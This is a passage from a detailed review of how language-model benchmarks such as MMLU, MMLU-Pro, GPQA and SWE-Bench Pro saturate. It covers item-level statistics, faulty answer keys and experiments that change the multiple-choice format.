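| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.0001 |

Akhtar and colleagues found that only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band when they made this change. The change can only lower an index, and for any test with more than a dozen questions, only a benchmark that started at 0.9 or above can still reach 0.7 afterwards. So at most 14 of the 29 benchmarks originally rated high or very high would still be rated that way. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks have more bunched scores, but its finding that "nearly half are saturated" depends on the formula.

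Counting every question does not make the index accurate either. Five equally good models would still get different scores by luck. If that luck were independent across models, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 1.6 standard errors of the difference apart, which gives an index of about 0.07. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5 because they answered the same questions, the index would be about 0.26. Both values fall in the study's low-saturation band, even though the benchmark could not separate the five models, which are equally good by assumption.

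The bands also don't match the paper's test of whether models differ. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically similar if the gap between their scores is less than 1.96 standard errors of the difference. They describe the gaps on TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam as larger than the uncertainty, but by their own estimates those gaps are 0.8 and 1.2 standard errors. Humanity's Last Exam is in the low-saturation band even though its top five models would count as statistically similar.

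Many leaderboards are out of date, use different procedures or leave out new models. If developers stop testing their best models on a benchmark, its top five may include a much older and weaker model. The wide gap between first and fifth place then makes the benchmark seem to separate top models, even though the best ones haven't been tested on it. The study also took its scores from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, and a benchmark that separated those models may not separate their successors.

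### Other definitions of saturation

Deveci and Ataman counted a benchmark as saturated once any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reached 80% on it. Using the companies' official results, they found that 27 of 52 reasoning benchmarks were saturated. That share is close to the 29 of 60 in the later study, but the later study measured how closely the top scores bunch together, not how high they are. LiveBench, where the best models score around 79%, would fall just short of the 80% mark, yet its bunching index is almost the highest possible. The invented Test B, with five models evenly spread from 82% to 94%, would pass the 80% mark although it separates all five.

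Age also looks much more important when benchmarks are judged by the 80% mark. Of the 25 benchmarks on which no model had passed 80%, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The other two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, are older tests of video understanding. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a benchmark that has passed the mark stays past it, so the share can only grow with age, and new benchmarks are usually designed to be hard for current models. Bunching can come and go as new models appear, which may be why Akhtar and colleagues found only a weak link between bunching and age.

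*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) measures how much room a benchmark leaves for scores to rise as models get better. This helps predict how long the benchmark will stay useful, but it does not show whether the benchmark separates today's models.

In a 2022 *Nature Communications* paper, Ott and colleagues mapped more than 3,700 benchmarks in image and language processing and found that many quickly approached saturation. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this work did not define saturation numerically or analyze its causes.

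### Why leaderboards can't identify the cause

The weak link between a benchmark's age and its saturation is the main evidence in these studies about what causes it, and it fits several explanations. Models improve every year, so an older benchmark is easier for current ones. Its questions have also had more time to spread across the internet and into training data, and developers have had longer to tune their models to its format, even without seeing the questions. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated exposure as the explanation, but acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the mechanism.

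The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also 21 months older on average. The defects may have helped the models' scores converge, or researchers may have found more defects in these benchmarks because they had more time and more reason to look.

Faulty scoring can also cause plateaus. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks graded by automated tests. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. On a leaderboard, this kind of plateau looks the same as one caused by the limits of the models' ability.

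Models with equal scores aren't necessarily equally good at the task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined written solutions to questions that the three strongest reference models had all answered correctly at the first attempt, so scores on these questions couldn't separate the three. Comparing solutions in pairs still helped predict the capability of 16 other models, but the benefit shrank when the researchers kept only questions that more of the strongest models had solved.

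When two models each score 91% on MMLU, a leaderboard doesn't show whether they missed the same questions. Both might have missed the same 9% because the answer key is wrong there, or they might have missed entirely different questions, with one failing in law and the other in physics.

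## Question-by-question studies: items that no longer separate models, and wrong answer keys

Results on individual questions can resolve some of the uncertainty that total scores leave. Some researchers have studied MMLU at this level by fitting item response theory curves to the answers of many models, and others by having experts check the questions and the answer key.

### What MMLU's total score tracks

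Paquin and Jain fitted the two-parameter curve to the answers of 1,000 models on all 14,042 test questions. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which was Hugging Face's ranking of freely downloadable models, and the largest had more than 180 billion parameters. The difficulty estimates from two random halves of 500 models each had a correlation of 0.99, so the estimates are precise for this group of models.

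They mainly argue that MMLU's total score measures recall of facts more than reasoning. 78% of the questions fall outside the subjects that MMLU's creators classed as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Of the 50 models with the highest total scores, 92% were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions, but only 78% were on the STEM questions.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, partly because STEM has fewer questions, which makes its ranking noisier. When Paquin and Jain drew random sets of the same size from the whole test, 14% of the top 50 dropped out, compared with 22% for STEM, and chance could explain the difference. STEM is also a poor stand-in for reasoning, since it includes college biology, which requires a lot of recall, and excludes formal logic. Ability in the two groups is almost perfectly correlated, so the total leans towards subjects such as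 law and history mainly because MMLU has more questions about them.

Paquin and Jain also tried to predict difficulty from nine features of a question's wording, such as the depth of its reasoning steps and the rarity of its words. These features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. A regression on a small language model's encoding of the question and its options explained about 13%. Test makers therefore can't reliably tell from the text which questions will be hard for models, and have to run models to find out.

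The results apply only loosely to top models. The sample contains no closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and many of its 1,000 entries are variants of one another, drawn from 50 combinations of model family and size. Even so, much of the test was too easy for the strongest model in the sample. On the fitted scale, the average question's difficulty is near 0 and that model's ability is 3.1. If a question of average difficulty has a discrimination of 1, the model has a 96% chance of answering it correctly. The question then gives about a sixth of the information it would give about a model with a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

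Some gaps in rank also meant little. The leaderboard included seven pairs of duplicate models whose total scores agreed to within 0.1 percentage points, yet one pair was 11 places apart overall and one was 23 places apart on STEM.

### Questions with little or no discrimination

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* measures discrimination more simply, as the correlation between models' results on one question and their scores on the rest of the test. A negative value means stronger models tend to do worse on the question than weaker ones.

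Across 66 models from before November 2023, success on one of the 567 MMLU questions studied had a correlation of 0.84 with scores on the other questions. When the researchers sorted the models into six groups by those scores, the success rate on this question rose steadily from the weakest group to the strongest. Two other questions had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. Such questions may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. But with only 66 models, chance typically shifts a correlation near zero by about 0.12, so a slightly negative value is not enough to show that a question is flawed.

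The paper also covers 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using 72 models released after June 2024. A smaller share of these questions had low discrimination. This was also true within most groups of questions of similar difficulty, although the two tests were still taken by different sets of models. Even so, a substantial share of the MMLU-Pro questions were already very easy for the newer models.

The researchers looked for groups of MMLU-Pro questions on which models tended to succeed or fail together. The four main groups seemed to reflect multi-step calculation, recall, explaining concepts and judging practical cases, and they did not follow the benchmark's subjects. GPT-5 proposed these labels and the researchers revised them, so they are tentative.

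Takayama and Shimizu used many more models (6,544) and fitted each MMLU subject separately. Their results for the three subjects with the highest average discrimination and the three with the lowest are below. Difficulty is measured in standard deviations from the average model's ability in that subject. The difficulty figures exclude questions with zero discrimination, on which the fitted chance of a correct answer did not rise with ability.

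| Subject | Questions | Average discrimination | Questions with zero discrimination | Median difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 1.93 | 5 | −0.94 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 1.88 | 97 | −0.93 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 1.87 | 62 | −0.90 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.24 | 58 | 1.19 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.17 | 46 | 2.11 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 0.16 | 121 | 2.33 |

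The easiest of these subjects have the highest discrimination, and a large share of the questions in all three mathematics subjects seem useless for ranking models. This does not mean that politics questions separate top models better than mathematics questions do.

### Why item values depend on the models tested

Discrimination measures the slope of a question's curve only at its steepest point, where a model's ability equals the question's difficulty. For the politics questions, that point is about one standard deviation below the average model's ability. A steep curve there separates weak models from average ones, but the curve is flat among the strongest models.

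The next table shows this for two illustrative questions, each with the average discrimination and median difficulty of its subject. It uses Takayama and Shimizu's version of the curve, which multiplies the discrimination by 1.702.

| Model's ability | Chance of success, politics | Chance of success, high school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 45.4% | 29.0% |
| Average | 95.7% | 34.8% |
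| 2 standard deviations above average | 99.99% | 47.8% |
| 3 standard deviations above average | Over 99.99% | 54.5% |

The politics question separates the two weaker models by 50 points and the two stronger ones by less than a hundredth of a point. The mathematics question separates the stronger pair by almost seven points, although its discrimination is a twelfth of the politics question's.

The low values in mathematics also reflect which models were tested and how they were scored. Nearly all the models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and most were weak at mathematics. For these models, Takayama and Shimizu used the probability each one gave to the correct letter, without letting it work through the problem first. A question can't show which models are better if most of them are close to guessing.

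High school mathematics had the lowest discrimination of any subject in Takayama and Shimizu's data, but it separated stronger models well when they had time to reason. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were current in January 2025 on 268 of the subject's 270 questions. Wrong answers ranged from 62 for Mistral Small to one for OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, with 21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for GPT-4o. The six best results ranged only from one to three mistakes, so the subject already had little room left to separate the strongest models.

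Paquin and Jain's data show the same dependence on a smaller scale. They estimated question difficulty separately for 99 early models, such as Llama 2, and 606 later ones, such as Llama 3. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, though they were precise enough to allow one as high as 0.97. Difficulty also varied between model families. Between 30% and 45% of the questions were noticeably easier or harder for Mixtral, Solar and Yi models than for Llama models of similar overall ability.

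None of these studies shows how many MMLU questions still separate today's strongest models. Counting them would require answers to each question from many different top models, and only a few companies make such models.

### Questions that nearly every model solves

The share of questions that nearly all models get right is a cruder measure, but it needs fewer models. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) calculated this share in *MMGist* for 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that combine text and images. They gave each question eight times to each of 12 models, ranging from small, cheap ones to leading ones. The average success rate was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. That share would probably be higher for leading models alone.

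Stricter definitions give much lower shares. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 108 text-generating models on 20,986 questions from seven other benchmarks. All 108 gave the same answer to 8% of the questions, and that answer was usually correct.

Yuan and colleagues then built a shorter test by removing questions that models could often answer without seeing the image, questions that nearly all models solved, and questions with confirmed faults. This left 7,262 questions, or 31% of the original set. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98), but the gap between first and fifth place grew from 7.3 to 11.1 points.

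Yuan and colleagues report that the shorter test separates models 78% better. That figure is the increase in the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. Most of the increase comes from the lower average, since the standard deviation rose by only about 20%.

A wider gap between two models' scores is not necessarily stronger evidence that one is better. Suppose one model answers 20 more questions correctly than another on a test of 1,000, and both get the same 500 easy questions right. Removing those 500 doubles the lead from two points to four, but the models still disagree on exactly the same questions, so a paired comparison gives the same result. Removing easy questions makes a test cheaper to run and its gaps easier to see. To separate the models more reliably, the test's makers have to replace the easy questions with ones on which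 the models differ.

### What experts found wrong with MMLU

Wrong answer keys can also spoil questions, and the largest check of MMLU's key dates from 2024. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts review 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. The resulting set of 5,700 questions is called MMLU-Redux. Wherever possible, the reviewers traced a question to its original source. They sorted the faults into five types:

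| Fault | Example or typical cause |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include |
| Unclear options | Part of a chemistry question has ended up as option A, and the original option D is missing |
| No correct answer | The makers cut five options to four and dropped the right one |
| Several correct answers | Two options mean the same thing |
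| Wrong key | The source gives B, but MMLU lists C |

More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault. The sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, and the estimate for MMLU as a whole is 6.49%. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its questions. About a third of its questions had a wrong answer key, often for something simple, such as the description of a pandemic. Logical fallacies was next, at 26%.

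These rates depend partly on judgement. In five of the worst subjects, three reviewers checked the same questions independently. They agreed perfectly on which questions were faulty in formal logic, but their agreement in human sexuality was only 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many professional law questions assume US law without mentioning it, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a fault.

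Gema and colleagues then compared ten leading models of the time on the five worst subjects, with and without the faulty questions. In virology, removing those questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from eighth among the ten to a four-way tie for first. That change could easily be luck, because only 43 virology questions were free of faults, and the best and worst of the ten models were about three correct answers apart on them. The large rank changes that Gema and colleagues report, such as Llama's move from 16th to first in virology, compare ranks on a leaderboard of dozens of models with ranks among only the ten.

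GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, one of the largest changes. Removing the faulty questions can't explain this drop, because the reviewers removed only a minority of the questions and GPT-4 had originally gotten only 9% wrong. The two runs must have differed in some other way.

### How wrong keys change the scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 60 of them have a wrong key, with the true answer among the other options. The ceiling is then 94%, and two less accurate models could compare like this:

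| | Correct on the 940 sound questions | Matches with the 60 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 940 | 0 | 94.0% |
| Model A | 921 (98%) | 0 | 92.1% |
| Model B | 902 (96%) | 30 | 93.2% |

Model A is better on the sound questions, but model B scores higher because its answers match half of the wrong keys. Model B would have tied with model A by matching 19 of them. It might have memorised the key in training, or it might make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

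If model B had matched none of the wrong keys, it would have scored 90.2%, and model A's lead would have been 1.9 points instead of 2. Wrong keys alone therefore barely narrow the gap. They distort the comparison much more when one model reproduces the mistakes more often than the other.

Land and Bikel found what may be a real case of this. They fitted each question's item response curve twice, first assuming that the strongest possible model would always agree with the answer key and then assuming that it never would. If the second curve fits the answers better, the key is probably wrong. In a check that used GPT-5.4 and other strong models instead of human experts, 95% of the 200 questions this method marked as most suspicious had a wrong label.

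Most of these benchmarks test reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for similar models. The 40 million pairs of answers it trained on came from public sources and may have included test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel's data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

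Gema and colleagues noticed that models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in MMLU's professional law and formal logic subjects, and suggested that the models had memorised the answer key. A simpler explanation for law is that a model that assumes US law will agree with the key if a question's only fault is that it doesn't name the country.

Wrong keys also distort the fitted statistics. Paquin and Jain's curves can't slope downwards, so when strong models' answers don't match a wrong key, the question looks hard. The questions that MMLU-Redux marks as faulty had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. A harder test built from the questions that look hardest in MMLU would therefore contain a disproportionate number of its mistakes. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in tests with images. Every model failed on the same 695 questions,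 and reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of those were faulty.

### How much of the bunching wrong keys explain

As models improve, wrong keys account for a larger share of the points they lose. Suppose again that 6% of a test's keys are wrong and a model never agrees with them. If the model scores 50%, wrong keys account for 6 of its 50 lost points, or 12%. At 92%, they account for 6 of 8, or 75%. Wrong keys that barely mattered when MMLU was new can therefore cause most of a strong model's apparent errors.

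GPT-4o scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on those without errors. Roughly nine tenths of the points it lost came from faulty questions.

If 6.49% of the questions in MMLU as a whole are faulty, a perfect model that never agreed with the key on those questions would score 93.5%. A perfect model would probably score higher, because it would sometimes agree with the key when a question is unclear or has two correct answers. The highest published score in Agarwal and Jain's survey is 90.6%, about three points below 93.5%, so faulty questions can't account for all the points that model lost unless the reviewers missed many faults.

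Removing the faulty questions did not consistently spread out the scores of the ten models in Gema and colleagues' comparison, as it should have if wrong keys were the main reason the scores were similar. The table leaves out the human sexuality subject because of the inconsistent runs.

| Subject | Gap between best and worst, all questions | Gap between best and worst, sound questions only |
|---|---|---|
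| Virology | 5 points | 7 points |
| Logical fallacies | 9 points | 8 points |
| College chemistry | 12 points | 12 points |
| Professional law | 11 points | 16 points |

The gap widened in two subjects, stayed the same in one and shrank slightly in the other. Some widening would be likely by chance, because removing questions makes the scores noisier.

A clearer test comes from Vendrow and colleagues, who cleaned all or part of 15 older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions, on which a perfect model should score 100%. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, then corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. This method can miss a fault if every model agrees with the key. Their labels matched those in MMLU-Redux on 99 of the 100 high school mathematics questions that could be compared. On the remaining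 question, an MMLU-Redux reviewer had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

How much the faults mattered varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Badly written | Wrong key | Share of models' errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |

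In high school mathematics, almost every error was the model's own, but the leading models still scored close together, with one to three mistakes each. On SVAMP, faults in the benchmark caused most of the errors. Correcting them did not separate the leading models either, because most of the strongest then made one mistake or none on 273 questions.

Wrong answer keys can therefore explain why strong models score a few points below 100%, and they can change the order of models that are a point or two apart, but they can't explain why strong models do about equally well on questions without faults. Correcting the key is still useful because it shows which of the remaining errors are real mistakes by the model. For example, Vendrow and colleagues found that an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the answer to a division problem when it was already a whole number.

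### Faults in newer benchmarks

Errors in a benchmark can carry over into later benchmarks that reuse its questions. Gema and colleagues found errors from MMLU in MMLU-Pro, and Land and Bikel found errors from MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks.

Newer tests can also have serious faults. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder programming test, SWE-Bench Pro (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In each SWE-Bench Pro task, a model must add a feature to an existing program, and hidden automated tests, which serve as the answer key, check whether it succeeded. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

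In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five experienced software engineers checked each suspicious task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

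Some hidden tests require details that are missing from the instructions, so they reject working programs. Some instructions leave out necessary requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and accept incomplete work. The engineers considered this last fault the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, even though about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, which can't show whether its work was correct. Two leading models could differ by several points just because one passed more of these tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

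## Experiments on the multiple-choice format and on multi-step reasoning

Results on individual questions show where models differ, but not whether they would differ more if the questions came in another form. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same questions in two forms and comparing its scores. They have used such experiments to check three criticisms of MMLU, any of which could explain why models of different ability score alike: that the options give answers away, that picking an answer is much easier than producing one, and that the questions need little multi-step reasoning.

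### Answering without the question

A model's *choices-only accuracy* is its score when it sees the options but not the question, and measuring it is the simplest way to find out what the options reveal. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

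| | Options per question | Score by chance | Choices-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 2 | 50% | 83% |

If the model recognised the right option on some questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it would have to recognise about 19% of the answers on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro to reach these scores. Extra options make a blind guess less likely to succeed, but they can also make the right answer stand out. A language model wrote many of the extra options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this makes wrong options easier to spot. In one MMLU-Pro biology question, the right option lists six parts of a cell, while each of the other nine lists three. In a chemistry question, the right answer is 0, the only option without a unit.

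These scores show how much information the options contain, which is more than a model normally uses. Before the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models without training them for the task. After adjusting for chance, they found that all but two got less out of MMLU-Pro's options than out of MMLU's. Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, got more out of MMLU-Pro's options than other models got out of MMLU's.

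Hints in the options matter only on questions that a model can't answer without them. Suppose two models know the answers to 90% and 85% of the questions on a four-option test. If they guess blindly on the rest, they score 92.5% and 88.75%, a gap of 3.75 points. If hints raise their success on the remaining questions to 39%, they score 93.9% and 90.85%, a gap of 3.05 points. Hints therefore narrow the gap, but on a test as long as MMLU it would still be easy to detect.

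### Guessing the question from its options

A model can also do well without seeing the question by using relevant knowledge. If the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and answer that question.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for such strategies in models' written reasoning. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a school science test. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. On MMLU, the guessed question matched the real one 77%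 of the time when the model then picked the right option, and 13% of the time when it picked a wrong one.

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. In this study it passed some basic checks. For example, when the researchers planted an obvious cue in the options, the models mentioned it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger can't rule out that a model had seen the MMLU questions in training and recognised one from its options, although no guess repeated a question word for word.

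*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) separates shortcuts that let a model bypass the question from cases where the model infers the question from the options. Three strong models answered from the options alone and wrote down the question they thought they were answering. A test question counted as having a shortcut only if the majority answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On the original TruthfulQA, the models got 83% of the answers right, but only 6% of the questions had a shortcut. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro the share was 12%, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

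Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues also ranked ten models by their results on 12 benchmarks, with and without the questions that had shortcuts. The order was identical, even though the top four models were within two points of each other. Such shortcuts therefore seem to explain little of why top models score so close together.

### Producing an answer instead of picking one

Hiding the options instead of the question tests whether a model can produce the answer itself. The difficulty is grading, because people and models can word a correct answer in many ways. Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*, which works as follows:

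1. The model under test sees the question without options and writes an answer.
2. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the written answer and the correct option from the benchmark.
3. The matcher decides whether the written answer means the same as the correct option. If it does, the model under test gets the point.

The matcher does not have to solve the question, so even a small model can do the job. To check this, the researchers used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions whose answers a computer program can verify by fixed rules. They measured each grading method's agreement with that program using Scott's π:

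π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of questions on which two graders agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. π is 0 when the graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If both graders mark 70% of answers correct, they would agree on 58% of all answers by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, π is 0.76.

| Grading method on MATH | Agreement with the program (π) |
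|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3, a large model | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with a small Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging answers without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Asking the tested model whether each option is true, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the program disagreed, the model picked the right option but had failed to produce the right answer.

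The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice. The matcher and the program grade the same text, but the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt, and a model that tries a problem twice may succeed only once. All the answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The 0.26 shows that picking the right option was weak evidence that this model could solve the problem, but it doesn't show that multiple choice would rank models in the wrong order.

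Many answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are in ordinary language, which no simple program can check, so two of the researchers graded about 800 answers per test from four leading models of the time. They kept only the questions that made sense without options and had a single correct answer, which left 493 on MMLU-Pro and 126 on GPQA Diamond. On these questions, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice grading agreed with the human grader much less, as did models that judged answers without a reference.

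The format also affected the ranking of 17 models, and some of the changes were statistically significant. When the models had to write their own answers, Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers had optimised these chat models for conversation, where users don't supply answer options.

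Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored about 60%. Chandak and colleagues conclude that scores still have room to rise on tests that look saturated as multiple choice. But lower scores don't necessarily separate models better. With 126 questions and scores around 60%, two models must be about 12 points apart to be distinguishable, or about 9 points in a typical paired comparison. The full multiple-choice version needs a smaller gap to distinguish models scoring around 90%.

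Removing the options also changes what a test covers. More than half the questions in MMLU-Pro were unsuitable for answer matching. The rest leaned towards science and engineering, because questions in law, history and psychology often depend on their options. The researchers also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once.

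### Reasoning with the options in view

Across 15 benchmarks, Raman and colleagues found that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in their own words. The difference was larger for reasoning models.

Blind guessing explains only part of the gain from seeing the options. Suppose a model can produce the right answer to 60% of four-option questions without seeing the options. Guessing on the rest would raise its score to 70%. If it scores 90%, the other 20 points must come from some better use of the options, which Raman and colleagues call exploitation.

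When a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them, it had worked out an answer and picked the nearest option in only about 23% of cases. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually solve a multiple-choice question as if it were open-ended, and if their result isn't among the options, they try again or check the options one by one. They can therefore catch a mistake they would have missed when answering an ordinary user.

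Nearly all the reasoning models in Raman and colleagues' study scored above 90% when they could see the answer options. Much of the difference between them appeared only when they had to write their own answers. In that format, OpenAI's o3 scored 77%. This result is the most direct evidence that multiple choice can hide differences between strong models.

The size of the effect is less certain. Raman and colleagues graded written answers by fixed rules, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as wrong. Some of the 30 to 40 points may therefore reflect strict grading. The figure also combines many benchmarks, including mathematics and programming tests that were originally open-ended.

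*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) gives an estimate for MMLU alone from a smaller experiment, which used 20 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. In one version, models saw the options while reasoning. In the other, they reasoned and answered without seeing them, and a language model then matched each answer to an option.

| | Options in view | Options hidden | Difference |
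|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 85.8% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.3% | 70.4% | 4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6% | 59.7% | 6.0 points |

These differences are far smaller than 30 points, partly because a vague or slightly wrong answer in the hidden version could still lead the matcher to the right option. Some MMLU questions make no sense without their options, though, which lowers scores in the hidden version for reasons unrelated to ability. Hiding the options widened GPT-4.1 mini's lead over Qwen2.5 7B from 13.9 to 15.4 points, but with 1,140 questions, a change that small could be luck.

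### Mixing the options of several questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) keeps the options but makes them harder to eliminate. Its method, *answer pooling*, combines all the options from several questions about the same topic or text into one shuffled list. The model must assign one option to each question and may use each option only once.

In an invented example, one question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Lima, Oslo and Cairo. Another asks which Australian city has a famous opera house on its harbour and offers Sydney, Perth, Darwin and Hobart. A model that knows only that Lima, Oslo and Cairo are outside Australia can answer the first question by elimination. If the options from both questions are combined into one list, the model also has to rule out Sydney, Perth, Darwin and Hobart.

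Pooling makes it much harder to get a whole group right by luck. With five separate four-option questions, the chance is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. In a pool there are 20 options for the first question, 19 for the second, and so on, so the chance is:

1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1 in 1.9 million

A model that recognises the right answers should do equally well in both formats, provided no other option in the pool also fits. Eltahir and colleagues therefore use *elimination credit* to mean the accuracy a model loses when the options are pooled. The table shows results for six of the 11 models they tested on text. The GPQA questions include some from outside the Diamond subset.

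| | MMLU-Pro, separate | MMLU-Pro, pooled | Credit, in points | GPQA, separate | GPQA, pooled | Credit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.8% | 88.6% | 1.2 | 88.7% | 81.2% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 77.6% | 72.2% | 5.4 | 64.8% | 56.6% | 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 68.7% | 7.8 | 65.5% | 50.8% | 14.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.5% | 51.8% | 20.7 | 51.1% | 37.6% | 13.5 |
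| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 25.0% | 17.6 | 31.6% | 23.4% | 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 31.2% | 11.2 | 31.1% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

The longer list probably isn't what lowers the scores. On QuALITY, a reading test, the researchers replaced every wrong option in the pool with a correct answer from an unrelated group of questions. The list stayed the same length, but every model scored at least as well as it had on separate questions.

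Eltahir and colleagues report that the weakest models gain the most from elimination. This fits the results on QuALITY, where the credit was 3 points for the strongest model and 24 points for two of the weaker ones. The pattern is less regular on the exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 26B had the largest credit although it ranked fourth of the 11 models. On GPQA, the weakest model lost almost nothing.

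Models may keep much of the advantage of four-option questions even when the options are pooled. On QuALITY, 82% to 97% of the options they chose came from the question's own set of four, so they could usually tell which options belonged to which question. They could then eliminate or guess among those four as before. This would explain how a model close to chance on GPQA could keep nearly all of its score, and it suggests that the elimination credit underestimates how much the options help.

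Gemini 3.8 Flash, a top model, lost only 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro. Eltahir and colleagues don't interpret changes below 3 points, because regrouping the questions can shift scores by nearly that much. If other top models also lose about a point, elimination can't be hiding large differences between them. It could still affect their order, since top models are often less than a point apart.

The pooled MMLU-Pro questions may have been easy for a strong model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost the same on GPQA as on MMLU-Pro when the questions were separate, but it lost 7.5 points on GPQA when they were pooled. The researchers grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by 14 broad subjects and the GPQA questions by narrower fields, so an option from another MMLU-Pro question may seldom have been plausible.

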